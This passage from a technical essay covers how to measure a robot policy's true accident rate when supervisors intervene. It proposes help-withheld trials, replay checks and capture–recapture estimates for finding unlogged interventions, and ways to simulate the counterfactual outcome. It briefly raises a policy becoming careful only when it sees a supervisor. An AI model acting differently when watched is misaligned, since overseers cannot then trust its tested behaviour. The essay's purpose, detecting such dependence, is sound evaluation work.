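On a real robot, a visible supervisor could make the policy more careful or bolder. It may be more careful if training penalised takeovers, and bolder if takeovers carried no penalty and often led to a good outcome, as with the car that learned to head for the edge of the road.

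To look for either effect, the testers can repeat the same scenes under three conditions and withhold help in all of them:

- nobody is in view, and the tester watches by camera with a wireless emergency stop
- a bystander without a joystick stands where the supervisor usually stands
- the supervisor stands there with a disconnected joystick

The trials need a bystander because a robot that slows down near people should also slow down near a supervisor. If it behaves the same with both, it is probably responding to a person in the corridor, but if it is careful only when it sees the joystick, its caution depends on supervision. The three conditions have to run in random order, and the people in view should stand still in the same spot, since leaning forward when the robot gets close could itself be a signal.

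Counting collisions alone is a poor way to detect such a difference. The team would need about 750 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that the collision rate doubles from 3% to 6% when the supervisor leaves. The proposed speed near the box can be measured in every trial, so it may reveal a change in behaviour with far fewer trials.

This test is unnecessary if the policy's inputs contain no information about the person. But even a distance sensor may detect someone standing by the wall, so the team should check what the sensors pick up before skipping the test.

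### When the robot asks for help

Some robots can ask for help, as in ThriftyDAgger. Whether a request counts as caution depends on what the robot does if nobody answers, which testers can observe by leaving the request unanswered in a help-withheld trial.

If the robot stops, asks for help and stays where it is, it has detected a danger and avoided the accident without receiving any help. That is only part of learned caution, because the robot hasn't done its task. If the robot asks for help but keeps driving towards the box, the request alone doesn't prevent an accident. The testers should let each trial run to the time limit, because a robot may wait for a while and then drive on.

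Suppose the robot in the running example can stop and ask for help, and does so in 40 of the 60 dangerous trials and 20 of the other 940. If nobody answers, it has 20 collisions (2%) and leaves the parcels undelivered in the 60 trials where it asked. If a helper answers every request correctly, it still has 20 collisions, but all 60 of those parcels can arrive. The robot prevents collisions by deciding to stop, and the answers affect how many deliveries it completes. In an ordinary intervention, by contrast, the supervisor notices the danger.

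One objection is that the requests may come from separate software, at a rate the user chooses, rather than from the policy. A robot set to ask all the time would have no accidents but would also deliver nothing. The matched trials without a hazard would reveal such a robot, because it would ask for help in those too. In the example, the robot asks in 67% of the dangerous trials and about 2% of the harmless ones, so its requests depend on the danger.

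A team should report the robot's requests for help as a separate category, along with the accident rate when those requests go unanswered. To support a claim about the robot and its helpers together, the team should also run trials in which the helpers answer, with the delays expected in real use.

### How many trials

If a robot has a probability *p* of an accident in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without an accident is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 6%, the chance of 50 trials without an accident is 0.94^50, or about 5%.

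Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest accident rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence. For small rates, the answer is close to the "rule of three":

**highest plausible accident rate ≈ 3 / number of trials without an accident**

| Trials, all without an accident | Chance of this at a true rate of 6% | Highest plausible accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 26% |
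| 20 | 29% | 14% |
| 50 | 5% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.3% |

Supporting a claim of 0.3% therefore takes about 1,000 trials without an accident. Showing that a robot depends on its supervisor takes far fewer. Suppose the robot in the running example would, without help, collide in either 6% or 0.3% of trials. The team could run 100 trials and conclude that the rate is 6% if it sees two or more collisions. This rule would be wrong about 1.5% of the time if the true rate is 6%, and about 4% if it is 0.3%.

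A robot needs to be much better than 0.3% to have a good chance of passing the longer test. If its true rate were exactly 0.3%, it would get through 1,000 trials without an accident only 5% of the time, and at 0.1% it would do so 37% of the time. A team can plan for a few accidents by running more trials:

| Accidents allowed | Trials needed to support a claim of 0.3% |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 |
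| 1 | about 1,580 |
| 2 | about 2,100 |
| 3 | about 2,580 |

The team must choose its row before it starts. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) warns that stopping whenever the results look good raises the chance of a false conclusion, unless the statistical test allows for it. Suppose that a team tests a robot that collides in 6% of trials, restarts its count after every collision, and stops once it has 50 clean trials in a row. This takes about 350 trials on average, and the team has about a 95% chance of finishing within 1,000. If it publishes only the last 50, the robot looks safe. Sequential tests avoid this problem because they remain valid whenever the team stops. *AnyRank* uses them to rank several policies and needs up to 50% fewer trials on real robots than other rigorous methods.

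They put the usual number of real-robot trials at 20 to 30 per policy, which is too few for almost any claim about rare accidents. But 1,000 trials are feasible for short tasks. The robot arm that Zhou and colleagues tested made about 850 attempts at opening and closing a drawer in 24 hours. Chen and colleagues ran 180 trials across 18 tabletop tasks in 202 minutes, including resets. At that pace, 1,000 trials would take about 19 hours.

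Placing hazards on purpose can reduce the number further. Suppose that a box blocks the route in 100 of the 1,000 trials in the running example, and that all 60 collisions happen there. Then

**accident rate = share of trials with a hazard × accident rate when there is a hazard**

which is 10% × 60% = 6%. With a box on the route in every trial, the robot would collide in 60% of them, and even five trials would probably show the problem. To get the overall rate down to 0.3%, the rate with a box has to be 3% or lower, which takes about 100 clean trials instead of 1,000. The saving depends on two assumptions, that the team knows how often hazards occur in real use and that the robot has no accidents of a kind nobody thought to test.

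All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Running the same ten scenes 100 times each gives 1,000 trials, but they may provide little evidence about an eleventh scene. If accidents cluster in a few situations, the number of different scenes can matter more than the number of trials.

### How current evaluations limit the evaluator's influence

Most safeguards in use today are meant to make comparisons between policies fair. The most common is blinding, where the evaluator doesn't know which policy is running. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend blinding, alternating between policies in one session, and having different people do the demonstrations and the tests.

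An evaluator who doesn't know which policy is running can still help it. Suppose one policy would collide in 6% of trials and another in 2%, and a blinded evaluator prevents 95% of the collisions of both. In 1,000 trials each, collisions fall from 60 to 3 for the first policy and from 20 to 1 for the second. The evaluator has treated both policies alike, but the worse one gets more help because it gets into trouble more often. Both now look safe, and the difference between them could easily be chance.

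| Evaluation | Main safeguards | Open question about help |
|---|---|---|
| Kress-Gazit and colleagues | Blinding, written criteria, a checklist that includes collisions | Did the evaluator prevent any collisions? |
| RoboArena | Blinding, evaluators at seven universities | Did anyone step in during a trial? |
| AutoEval | Automatic resets and scoring | Did the trials it ran again contain accidents? |
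| RoboDojo | Official testers, hidden scenes, three blinded scorers | Which trials did the tester stop? |
| Mulligan | Blinding, testing separate from training | Which stops did the operator not count? |

In RoboArena, an evaluator receives only the network addresses of two policies, chooses a scene and a task, and runs both policies. The evaluator then submits a progress score for each, a preference between them and a written explanation. If the evaluator moved an object out of the way, readers would learn of it only from the explanation or the recording. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied evaluators who deliberately tamper with results. The policies also run on their owners' computers, so a hidden person could be controlling the robot, the same possibility that the organisers of RoboChallenge couldn't rule out.

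AutoEval removes the evaluator from almost every trial. A learned classifier scores the result, and the system calls a person only if it can't recover by itself. In the 24-hour run with the drawer, it called someone three times. The person put the objects back, and also moved the arm back if a motor had failed and the arm had fallen. With so few interventions, a person has little opportunity to give unreported help, and the system's report to users lists how often interventions occurred.

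For a safety claim, the larger gap in AutoEval is how it handles motor failures. The system reruns trials in which a motor fails and reports only trials without a failure. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 trials of one task and found that many attempts had ended in motor failure because of harsh contact with the scene. Excluding those attempts is reasonable for measuring how well the policy does its task, but an accident rate should include them. The report to users also includes the motor resets, so a reader could at least see how many there were.

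RoboDojo goes furthest in limiting developers' control over the test. A non-profit foundation maintains its leaderboard, and the organisers exclude commercial companies from the official evaluation. Three people score each video independently, without knowing which policy it shows. RoboDojo publishes the videos and scores and lets teams appeal. Each policy also has to pass a test on hidden scenes, which makes it harder to tune a policy to the public ones. A team can run its policy on its own server during development, but to appear on the verified leaderboard, it has to release the exact network and code it used so that others can run the policy without the team's involvement.

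The tester in RoboDojo may stop a trial if the robot's behaviour could damage the platform, for example by hitting the table or the frame around it. Scorers look at the final outcome and the steps completed, so a robot that the tester stopped just before a collision could get the same score as one that got stuck at that point. Each policy also has only 10 trials per task, so a robot with a 6% accident rate on a task would have a 54% chance of having no accidents in those trials.

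Ankile and colleagues come closest to a test with help withheld. They run their evaluations without interventions and keep them apart from the supervised episodes that produce training data. They give four reasons for testing separately instead of estimating failure rates from the interventions in those episodes. Separate tests let them compare policies from the same starting positions, and evenly spread positions give a more precise average than the difficult ones they choose for training. The test episodes also help them decide what data to collect next. Finally, an estimate based on interventions would count needless ones as failures.

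Their tests measure success, so a dropped pen and an arm that slams into the holder could both count simply as failures. To test caution with the same procedure, a team would have to record collisions separately, count every operator stop against the robot and add trials with deliberately placed hazards.

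## Finding help that is missing from the log

A team can run help-withheld trials only if it still has the robot and the policy. An auditor judging last year's trials may have only the records. In the running example, the operator's log contains 50 of the supervisor's 80 interventions, and nothing in it shows that 30 are missing, so the auditor has to look for signs of them elsewhere.

### Independent traces

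A takeover usually leaves traces outside the log. The joystick sends a signal, a camera may film the supervisor's hands, and the motors receive commands that the policy didn't produce. A trace is most useful if the operator doesn't control it, because whatever kept the intervention out of the log is then unlikely to have removed the trace too. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) makes a similar point about accident investigations, where damage or tampering can make a robot's own logs useless.

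| Trace | Help it can reveal | Help it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operator console | Logins, joystick movements and button presses | Hands, voices and any second console |
| Network traffic | Commands and messages from a remote operator | Everything that people do in the room |
| Emergency-stop circuit | Every power cut, with its time | Any help that leaves the power on |
| Continuous video of robot and staff | Nudges, moved objects, people stepping in | Remote operators and anything off camera |
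| Motor commands | Takeovers and teleoperation | Advice, scene changes and easy starts |
| Staff hours | Who was on duty, including remote staff | What they did |

Video and network traffic are best used together, because video won't show a remote operator and network traffic won't show someone touching the robot's arm. The video should also cover the time between trials, when people reset the robot and clear the scene.

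Network traffic is usually encrypted, so the auditor may see only when messages arrived and how large they were. If the policy runs on the robot itself, this can be enough to suggest human help, because a steady stream of incoming messages needs an explanation. Message timing and size reveal much less if the policy runs on a distant computer, as in RoboChallenge and RoboArena, because commands arrive over the network whether a policy or a person produces them.

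Staff hours are the crudest sign of unreported help, but they are hard to explain away. At one minute each, 1,000 trials take about 17 hours. If a team reports that its robot ran unattended but its timesheets show someone at the console for all 17 hours, the auditor should ask what that person was doing, though the hours alone don't prove that they helped.

### The replay check

If the team saved the policy and its sensor input, the auditor can look for takeovers directly by running the policy again and comparing its output with what the robot did:

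1. Load the exact policy version that ran in the trial.
2. Feed it the recorded sensor input in the original order, from the start of the trial.
3. Apply the same speed limits, smoothing and safety filter that the robot used.
4. Subtract the result from the executed action at every step.
5. Set aside the gaps that logged interventions explain, and look for the cause of the others.

Suppose the takeover in trial 412 were missing from the log. In the replay, the policy outputs a speed of 0.7 metres per second at 14.8 s and 15.0 s, but the executed speed was zero both times. Something other than the policy must have stopped the robot, and the auditor can check the video to see whether it was a person.

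Small gaps occur even when nobody helps, so the auditor needs a tolerance. The best way to set it is to replay trials in which nobody could intervene and measure the gaps. Suppose they are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres per second. At five steps a second, 1,000 one-minute trials contain 300,000 steps, and a tolerance of three standard deviations would flag about 810 of them by chance. Flagging only gaps that last for two steps in a row would leave about 2 false alarms, if errors at neighbouring steps are unrelated. Requiring three steps would remove those too, but would miss trial 412, where the supervisor had control for only two.

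### What causes false alarms

Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so running one twice on the same images can give two different actions. Recording the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, fixes this. *DiFR* (2025) applies this idea to language models, whose outputs also vary between runs because of harmless rounding differences. A trusted copy of the model uses the same seed, so its output should nearly match the original. The method almost perfectly detected models that ran on less precise, 4-bit numbers from only 300 tokens (words or parts of words) of output.

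Without the seed, the auditor can run the policy 1,000 times on the same input and count how often its output is close to the executed action. If the robot stopped but none of the runs produces a stop, the stop probably came from outside the policy. If 300 runs produce one, the auditor can't tell whether the policy or a person stopped the robot.

The policy's hidden memory is a second cause, because a replay that starts halfway through a trial begins with the wrong memory. If the policy outputs actions in batches, the auditor also needs to know when each batch began.

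Low-level controllers also change actions on their way to the motors. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that outputs 32 numbers at each step, of which a single-arm robot uses only 7. The robot's software may also clip, smooth or delay those 7. Suppose the corridor robot's controller averages each speed the policy proposes with the last executed speed. When the policy brakes from 0.8 metres per second to 0, the executed speed falls to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. The first gap between proposed and executed speed is 0.4 metres per second, although nobody touched the joystick. Here the robot moves faster than the policy proposed, whereas a rescue usually makes it slower, so the direction of the gap is a clue to whether a person intervened.

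The most awkward false alarms come from timing and dropped frames. Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues (2026), in *One Behavior, Out of Order*, give an example from ROS 2, a widely used system for passing messages between the parts of a robot's software. One part detects objects in camera images, and another plans a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest detections. If the detector runs slightly slower than usual, the planner computes its command at 40 milliseconds from image 2 instead of image 3. The code and the images are the same in both runs, but the commands can differ. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) traces such differences to three features of ROS 2:

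- when several messages arrive at about the same time, the system starts on whichever is ready first
- the order in which the parts run depends on computing and network delays
- the system provides no way to control the offset between two timers with the same period

In the replay check, an auditor who pairs each action with the wrong image may see a takeover that never happened. If a cautious policy brakes from 0.8 to 0 in one step, a replay that runs one image behind will show a gap of 0.8 between the logged and replayed actions at that step, larger than the gap in trial 412. If the replay runs two images behind, the gap will last for two steps and pass the test for a real takeover.

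The simplest remedy is to number the images and record which one the policy used for each action. Huang and colleagues go further and fix the times at which each part of the software reads its input and releases its output. They prove that the software's behaviour then doesn't depend on the machine's speed, as long as each part always gives the same output for the same input. They built this into a simulator, so a team would still have to add it to its robot.

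### What the replay check cannot see

The check compares actions, so it misses help that works by changing what the policy senses. If someone removes the box before the robot's camera can see it, the recorded images show an empty corridor. In the replay, the policy proposes 0.8 metres per second, the same speed the robot drove, so the gap is zero. Only the video, or a comparison of the scene with the written plan, could reveal that a box should have been there.

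Pushing the robot doesn't create a gap either, though it may show up as a difference between the commands and the robot's measured movement. Remote assistance can also pass the check. If someone remotely tells the robot to wait and the policy receives the message as input, the replay includes the message and reproduces the stop.

The check can also fail if the auditor receives the wrong version of the policy. If the team trained on its supervisor's corrections, version 32 might have learned from the takeover in trial 412 and now propose a speed of zero at 36 centimetres from the box. The replay would then match the executed speed, and the supervisor's stop would look like the policy's own. The auditor should check the policy's version against the log before starting.

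### Estimating how many interventions are missing

When a team hasn't saved the sensor input, the auditor can't run a replay. The auditor can still compare two incomplete lists of interventions to estimate how many are missing from both. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

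In the running example, the first list is the operator's log, with 50 interventions. For the second, a reviewer who hasn't seen the log watches the video of all 1,000 trials and finds 48. Of these, 30 are also in the log.

| | In the log | Not in the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found on video | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Not found on video | 20 | 12 (estimate) | 32 (estimate) |
| Total | 50 | 30 (estimate) | 80 (estimate) |

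The reviewer found 30 of the 50 logged interventions, or 60%. If the reviewer also found 60% of all the interventions, the 48 on the video list are 60% of the total, which is therefore 80. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* uses the same formula to combine two lists of deaths:

**estimated total = number on list A × number on list B / number on both**

The estimate here is 50 × 48 / 30 = 80 interventions. The two lists together contain only 68 different ones (50 + 48 − 30), which leaves an estimated 12 on neither list. Allowing for chance alone, a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 69 to 90.

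The estimate corrects the range for the unassisted accident rate. With only the log, the top of the range is 5.3%, below the true 6%. Adding the 18 interventions that only the reviewer found raises it to 7.1%, and using the estimated total raises it to 8.3%, the same as with a complete log. The auditor can't learn from capture–recapture which trials contained the 12 missing interventions or whether they prevented a collision.

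The French study lists four conditions for the method. In a robot evaluation, they would mean:

- an intervention's presence in the log doesn't affect the reviewer's chance of finding it
- the auditor can tell when an entry on one list and an entry on the other are the same intervention
- every intervention has the same chance of getting onto a given list
- both lists cover the same trials

Matching errors can change the result a lot. If clock differences made the auditor miss 6 of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise to 50 × 48 / 24 = 100. In the running example, each intervention ends its trial, so trial numbers are enough to match them. The estimate would also be too high if the reviewer listed things that weren't interventions.

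### When both sources miss the same help

The first and third conditions are the hardest to meet. Some interventions, such as grabbing the joystick and shouting, are obvious to everyone, but an operator can easily forget a subtler one, such as a light touch on the robot's side, and a reviewer can easily overlook it.

Suppose 20 of the 80 interventions were light touches that neither source recorded. The log contains 50 of the other 60, and the reviewer finds 48 of the same 60. If the two sources are independent for those 60, about 40 will be on both lists (50 × 48 / 60). The estimate is then 50 × 48 / 40 = 60. The lists contain 58 different interventions, so the auditor would think that only 2 were missing from both lists when 22 were.

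If both sources miss the same subtle help, the estimate is too low, and the robot seems to have needed less help than it did. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes the same problem in health surveys, where two samples may both be more likely to include severe cases. One source can also influence the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives the example of a doctor who learns from the police that a death was work-related and then registers it that way. In a robot lab, an operator might review the video before completing the log.

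The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the reviewer skips trials that the log already marks as assisted, because few interventions will then be on both lists. It also happens if each source tends to include interventions that the other misses. *Reporting of unintended events in an intensive care unit* compared reports by hospital staff with those of observers. The staff reported far fewer events, and different types of event. If operators mostly log takeovers and reviewers mostly notice nudges, the auditor should make a separate estimate for each type.

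An auditor can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources. The auditor could add the console's records as the third and make an estimate from each pair. If the three estimates are far apart, some of the sources probably depend on each other. Even if they agree, all three sources may have missed the same light touches.

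A better design is to choose the trials for video review at random. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) calls such a random sample an "anchor stream". The design is meant for monitoring disease in places such as retirement homes, where some residents come forward for testing and researchers then test a random sample of all residents. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains that random selection makes the second source independent of the first, even if the first is badly skewed.

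For the robot, the auditor could wait until the log is closed, draw 200 of the 1,000 trials at random, and have a reviewer examine them closely from every camera. On average the sample would contain 16 interventions, 10 of them in the log, which gives 50 × 16 / 10 = 80 again. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise, with an interval from about 60 to 100, but the reviewer can watch more carefully because there is only a fifth of the video. The method works only if the reviewer finds every intervention in the sample. To test this, the auditor could stage some light touches in separate trials and count how many the reviewer notices.

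### Recognising teleoperation from motion

An auditor without any of these records might hope to recognise a human operator from the way the robot moves. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition* describes early experiments that tested how well people can do this. A robot pointed or looked at something after either a fixed delay or one taken from a person's key presses, and people had to judge which kind of delay it was.

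In *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, a 2022 study at the Italian Institute of Technology, people did a button-pressing task alongside iCub, a humanoid robot. Either a person in another pair controlled iCub's presses, or a more human-like program did, slightly varying the timing of an average human. Participants could use only the timing to tell which was in control. According to Wells, in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects*, they judged after 100 trials and were right about 50% of the time when the program was in control and more than 50% when a person was. Human timing was therefore somewhat detectable, but a simple program could pass for a person. Button presses also contain far less information than an arm's movements.

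More information doesn't necessarily help viewers tell whether a person is controlling a robot. Li, Dendo and colleagues (2026, *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?*) showed 50 people clips of a Unitree G1 humanoid talking and gesturing, controlled by either a person or an AI system. Viewers rated each clip from −10 (AI) to 10 (human), and the average ratings for human-controlled and AI-controlled clips differed by only 0.34 points. The eight clips lasted 5 to 40 seconds and involved conversation, so the result may not apply to a robot that folds towels for an hour.

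*Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (Nakajima, 2026) reports the largest test, a survey of 9,341 people in six countries. Without any disclosure, viewers correctly judged whether a video contained teleoperation 52.4% of the time. They judged 64.7% of the teleoperated videos correctly, but only 44.6% of the others. If viewers who were wrong always chose the other option, they suspected teleoperation in 55.4% of the videos that had none. In a set where half the videos were teleoperated, a viewer who suspected teleoperation would then be right about 54% of the time. The real videos all came from one institute, which allowed Nakajima to confirm who was in control. The viewers were members of the public. Experts may do better, but the survey didn't measure their accuracy.

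Software has done better in at least one setting. Maresca, Grazioli and colleagues (*Are you a robot?*, 2024) trained classifiers to tell human drivers from a self-driving program in a simulator. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time from video and about 93% when they also had data such as the car's speed and acceleration. The program often braked and accelerated abruptly while the people drove smoothly, so the classifiers may have learned the habits of that one program.

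If the classifier were 93% accurate on both kinds of trial in the running example, it would flag about 74 of the 80 assisted trials and 64 of the 920 others, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. It would probably do worse, because Maresca and colleagues used stretches of 5 to 25 seconds, and the takeover in trial 412 lasted less than half a second.

Smoothness isn't a reliable sign of a human operator either. Kress-Gazit and colleagues measured how smoothly a robot arm approached a bowl, on a scale where more negative values mean jerkier motion. One policy's scores ranged from −2.72 to −11.13, and both extremes came from successful trials. Their policies had also learned from human teleoperation, as many robot policies do, and the better a policy copies its demonstrators, the more it will move like a person even when nobody is controlling the robot.

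As a Tesla Optimus fell at a Miami event, it moved its hands in a way that many viewers took for an operator removing a headset. An operator could have made that gesture, but a policy could also have copied it from a demonstration, so the video is weak evidence of human control. Viral videos are also poor evidence of how often a robot has an operator, because people share the strangest clips. Such a video is still a good reason to ask for the console and network records.

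A team can add a watermark to its policy to make it easier to recognise. Amir and colleagues replace the random part of a policy's actions with noise that follows a pattern set by a secret key, without changing how likely each individual action is. Using the key, they reliably detected the pattern in motion-capture recordings of a real wheeled robot and in video of simulated robots. Liu and colleagues hide a similar key in the policy's random seed and recover it from the executed actions. In 16 trials, their method could identify every marked policy with a false-alarm rate of 1%, though it failed in one setting under heavy smoothing or jitter.

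Both methods are meant to identify stolen policies. In principle, the watermark should vanish while a person steers, so its absence could reveal a trial that someone teleoperated from start to finish, but neither team tested this. Brief takeovers would be much harder to detect, because Amir and colleagues used about 50 seconds of motion for each test on the real robot. Their method also needs a policy that acts partly at random and a camera with a clear view of the robot throughout.

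## Estimating what would have happened without the intervention

In trial 412, the supervisor stopped the robot 36 centimetres from the box, so nobody will ever see what it would have done next. The same is true of every other intervention in the running example, and for this reason the record alone can only place the unassisted accident rate between 0.3% and 8.3%. To do better, the team has to estimate how many of the interventions prevented an accident:

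**unassisted accident rate = (accidents + interventions × share that prevented an accident) / trials**

A team can estimate this share by running simulations, comparing the moment with similar ones, or asking reviewers. Each method depends on a different assumption about how other people and objects would have reacted.

| Method | How it works | Assumption about other people and objects |
|---|---|---|
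| Simulation | Let the policy continue from the takeover in a simulator | They move as they did in the recording, or as a model predicts |
| Matched comparison | See how similar moments ended when nobody intervened | They would have reacted as others did in those moments |
| Review | Show people the seconds before the takeover and ask how the trial would have ended | They would have reacted as the reviewer imagines |

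### Simulating onward from the takeover

The simulation starts from the robot's position and speed at the takeover. In trial 412, the policy was proposing a speed of 0.7 metres per second, which would move the robot 14 centimetres between decisions. At that speed, the robot would be 22 centimetres from the box at 15.0 s and 8 centimetres away at 15.2 s, and would hit it about a tenth of a second later.

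The policy therefore has two more chances to stop. Whether it does depends on how it responds to two camera images, which the simulator has to produce because the real robot never recorded them. If the simulated box looks unlike a real one, the policy may respond differently.

Unlike a box, people and vehicles react to what happens around them. The simplest way to simulate them is to replay their recorded movements. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) does this with cars, keeping the other vehicle on its predetermined path whatever the simulated car does.

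Replay can create accidents that wouldn't have happened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives an example involving a car from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. The car's software starts to slow down for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, so the safety driver takes over and keeps up the speed. The driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the software stays in control and the car slows down. The replayed car behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

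Replay can also miss an accident that the intervention prevented. Suppose the supervisor of the corridor robot shouts while grabbing the joystick, and a visitor jumps back. The recording shows the visitor out of the way, but without the shout they might have stayed in the robot's path.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, consider replay reasonable for about the first second, because drivers need roughly that long to react. Trial 412 is within that limit, since contact would come half a second after the takeover. It would be outside the limit if the supervisor had stopped the robot three metres from a pedestrian.

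For longer stretches, the simulator needs a model of how people react, including how quickly they notice the robot and which way they step. With one fixed response, the simulator predicts either a collision or no collision for each intervention. Running the simulation many times with different reaction times gives a probability of collision instead. If the pedestrian gets out of the way in 30 of 100 runs, the intervention counts as 0.7 of a prevented collision.

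### The estimate in the running example

The team simulates all 68 interventions found in the log and the video review combined, and 48 (71%) end in a collision. The capture–recapture estimate is 80 interventions in total, so at the same rate about 56 would have ended in a collision. Adding the three real collisions gives about 59 in 1,000 trials, an unassisted accident rate of about 6%.

This calculation assumes that the 12 interventions nobody found were as likely to have prevented a collision as the others. They may have been less likely to, if people tend to overlook light touches and small corrections. But the assumption makes little difference here, because the rate would be 5.1% if none of the 12 prevented a collision and 6.3% if all of them did.

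Errors in the simulator can matter more:

| Simulator | Real number behind the 48 | Scaled to 80 interventions | Unassisted accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 48 | 56 | 5.9% |
| Misses one collision in five | 60 | 71 | 7.4% |
| One in five of its collisions is false | 38 | 45 | 4.8% |

The team can't tell from its 48 simulated collisions which row applies, but it could find out using trials in which help was withheld and the robot hit a foam box. It would start the simulator one second before each of these collisions and count how many the simulator reproduces. If the simulator reproduces 40 out of 50, it misses about 20%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 33%. The team should do the same with near misses to see how often the simulator turns them into collisions.

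### Waymo's 2020 study

Schwall and colleagues applied this method to real traffic. Their data cover 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all driven in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat. After each takeover, Waymo simulated what its software would have done and replayed the recorded movements of the other road users. If the simulated car overlapped with anyone's recorded position, Waymo replaced the recording with a model of human collision avoidance and checked again for contact.

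The cars had 20 actual contacts, and the simulations added 27. In two of the actual contacts, the operator had already taken over, and the simulated collision was worse than the actual one. Waymo counts those two as simulated, so the published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts, or 47 altogether.

The real contacts alone come to 3.3 per million miles, and all 47, including the simulated ones, come to 7.7. By this estimate, the operators prevented 57% of the contacts the software would otherwise have had. Eight of the 47 were severe enough to set off an airbag, and five of those eight happened only in simulation because an operator intervened.

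The simulation produced no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers. Since 29 takeovers led to simulated contact, there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers in all. Counting each one as an accident would have overstated the number of accidents by a factor of several hundred. In the running example, by contrast, 71% of interventions prevented a collision, so a team can't assume that the share of interventions that prevent collisions is the same for its robot as for another.

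Waymo ran the simulations with the software that was in the car at the time. A newer version had already benefited from what the company learned from those takeovers, so using it could have been misleading.

The results depend on Waymo's own models of other drivers, which give a single response to each situation. In one simulation, the Waymo car stops for a vehicle coming the wrong way down its lane at night, and the vehicle hits it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some takeovers without simulated contact might have ended in a collision if the other driver had been distracted. They suggest using probabilities in future.

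These figures describe the software of 2019, when Waymo could report only 65,000 miles without anyone behind the wheel. By June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million such miles. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Nobody in the car can take over, so Waymo can count these crashes without simulating what would have happened if a driver had not intervened, although the cars may still have had remote assistance.

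Waymo calls that comparison retrospective and decides separately whether new software is ready. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes Waymo's twelve criteria for this decision. Waymo combines evidence from simulation, real-world driving and closed-course tests, according to its chief safety officer's *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee (Peña, 2026). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes one method, which tests the software in conflicts that other road users start. According to the paper's 2022 version, Waymo also compares the simulated results with test-track runs of the same software.

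### Learned simulators

Building a simulator by hand takes a lot of work, so a team may prefer a world model, a network trained on recordings to predict the camera images that will follow a given action. To estimate what would have happened in a particular trial, a world model needs that trial's data from both before and after the takeover.

Suppose a cleaner steps out of a doorway at 15.1 s in trial 412, just after the supervisor stops the robot. A world model that receives only the images up to 14.8 s has no information about the cleaner, so it might generate a plausible corridor with nobody in it.

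Zhang and colleagues measured this problem in a driving simulator, where they could run the same scene twice with different actions. Their 186 cases included cars pulling out of side streets and cars cutting in. On their scale, a prediction scores 0 if it resembles a run in which the event never happened and 1 if it matches what would really have followed. Two world models that received only the earlier images and the new action scored 0.38 and 0.31. Their scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 when they also received the images recorded afterwards, adjusted to the new camera position. The other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so the test doesn't cover how they would have reacted.

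In the running example, each intervention ends the trial, so the cameras should keep recording for several seconds afterward. Otherwise, the team will lose this evidence.

World models can predict task success accurately. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present HF-WM, a world model that predicts video of a robot arm from a starting image and a list of actions. They tested it on six policies from the RoboArena leaderboard, using the same 90 sessions for each. GPT-5 judged from the predicted videos whether the robot had succeeded. The predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983 and differed from them by 2.41 percentage points on average.

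This doesn't establish that HF-WM would predict rare accidents accurately. If an arm hits a bowl in reality but misses it in the predicted video, both count as failures, so a model could get every success rate right without ever showing a collision. The average error of 2.41 points is also about eight times the accident rate of a robot that has accidents in 0.3% of its trials. Such a robot would have a 76% chance of completing 90 sessions without an accident, so there would usually be no accident to check the prediction against.

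Predictions can also correlate highly with real accident rates when they are consistently too high or too low. If a model predicted exactly half of each policy's accident rate, its predictions would correlate perfectly with the real rates.

Accidents are also rare in the training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Tu and colleagues found that six other world models did worse on failed runs than on successful ones. They reduced this gap in HF-WM by altering the actions from successful runs and rewarding predictions that followed the new actions and looked physically plausible. Before this training, the model showed a cup hanging in the air after the gripper released it. The training used no real videos of what the altered actions would have done, so a predicted collision may look plausible and still be wrong.

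HF-WM also received the actions that the policy had taken in each real session. After an intervention, there is no record of the actions the policy would have taken without help. The policy would have to choose each action from the model's predicted images, and errors in those images could build up.

### Comparing with moments when nobody intervened

A matched comparison uses observed outcomes instead of predictions. The team finds situations similar to the moment of the intervention in which nobody stepped in, and checks how they ended.

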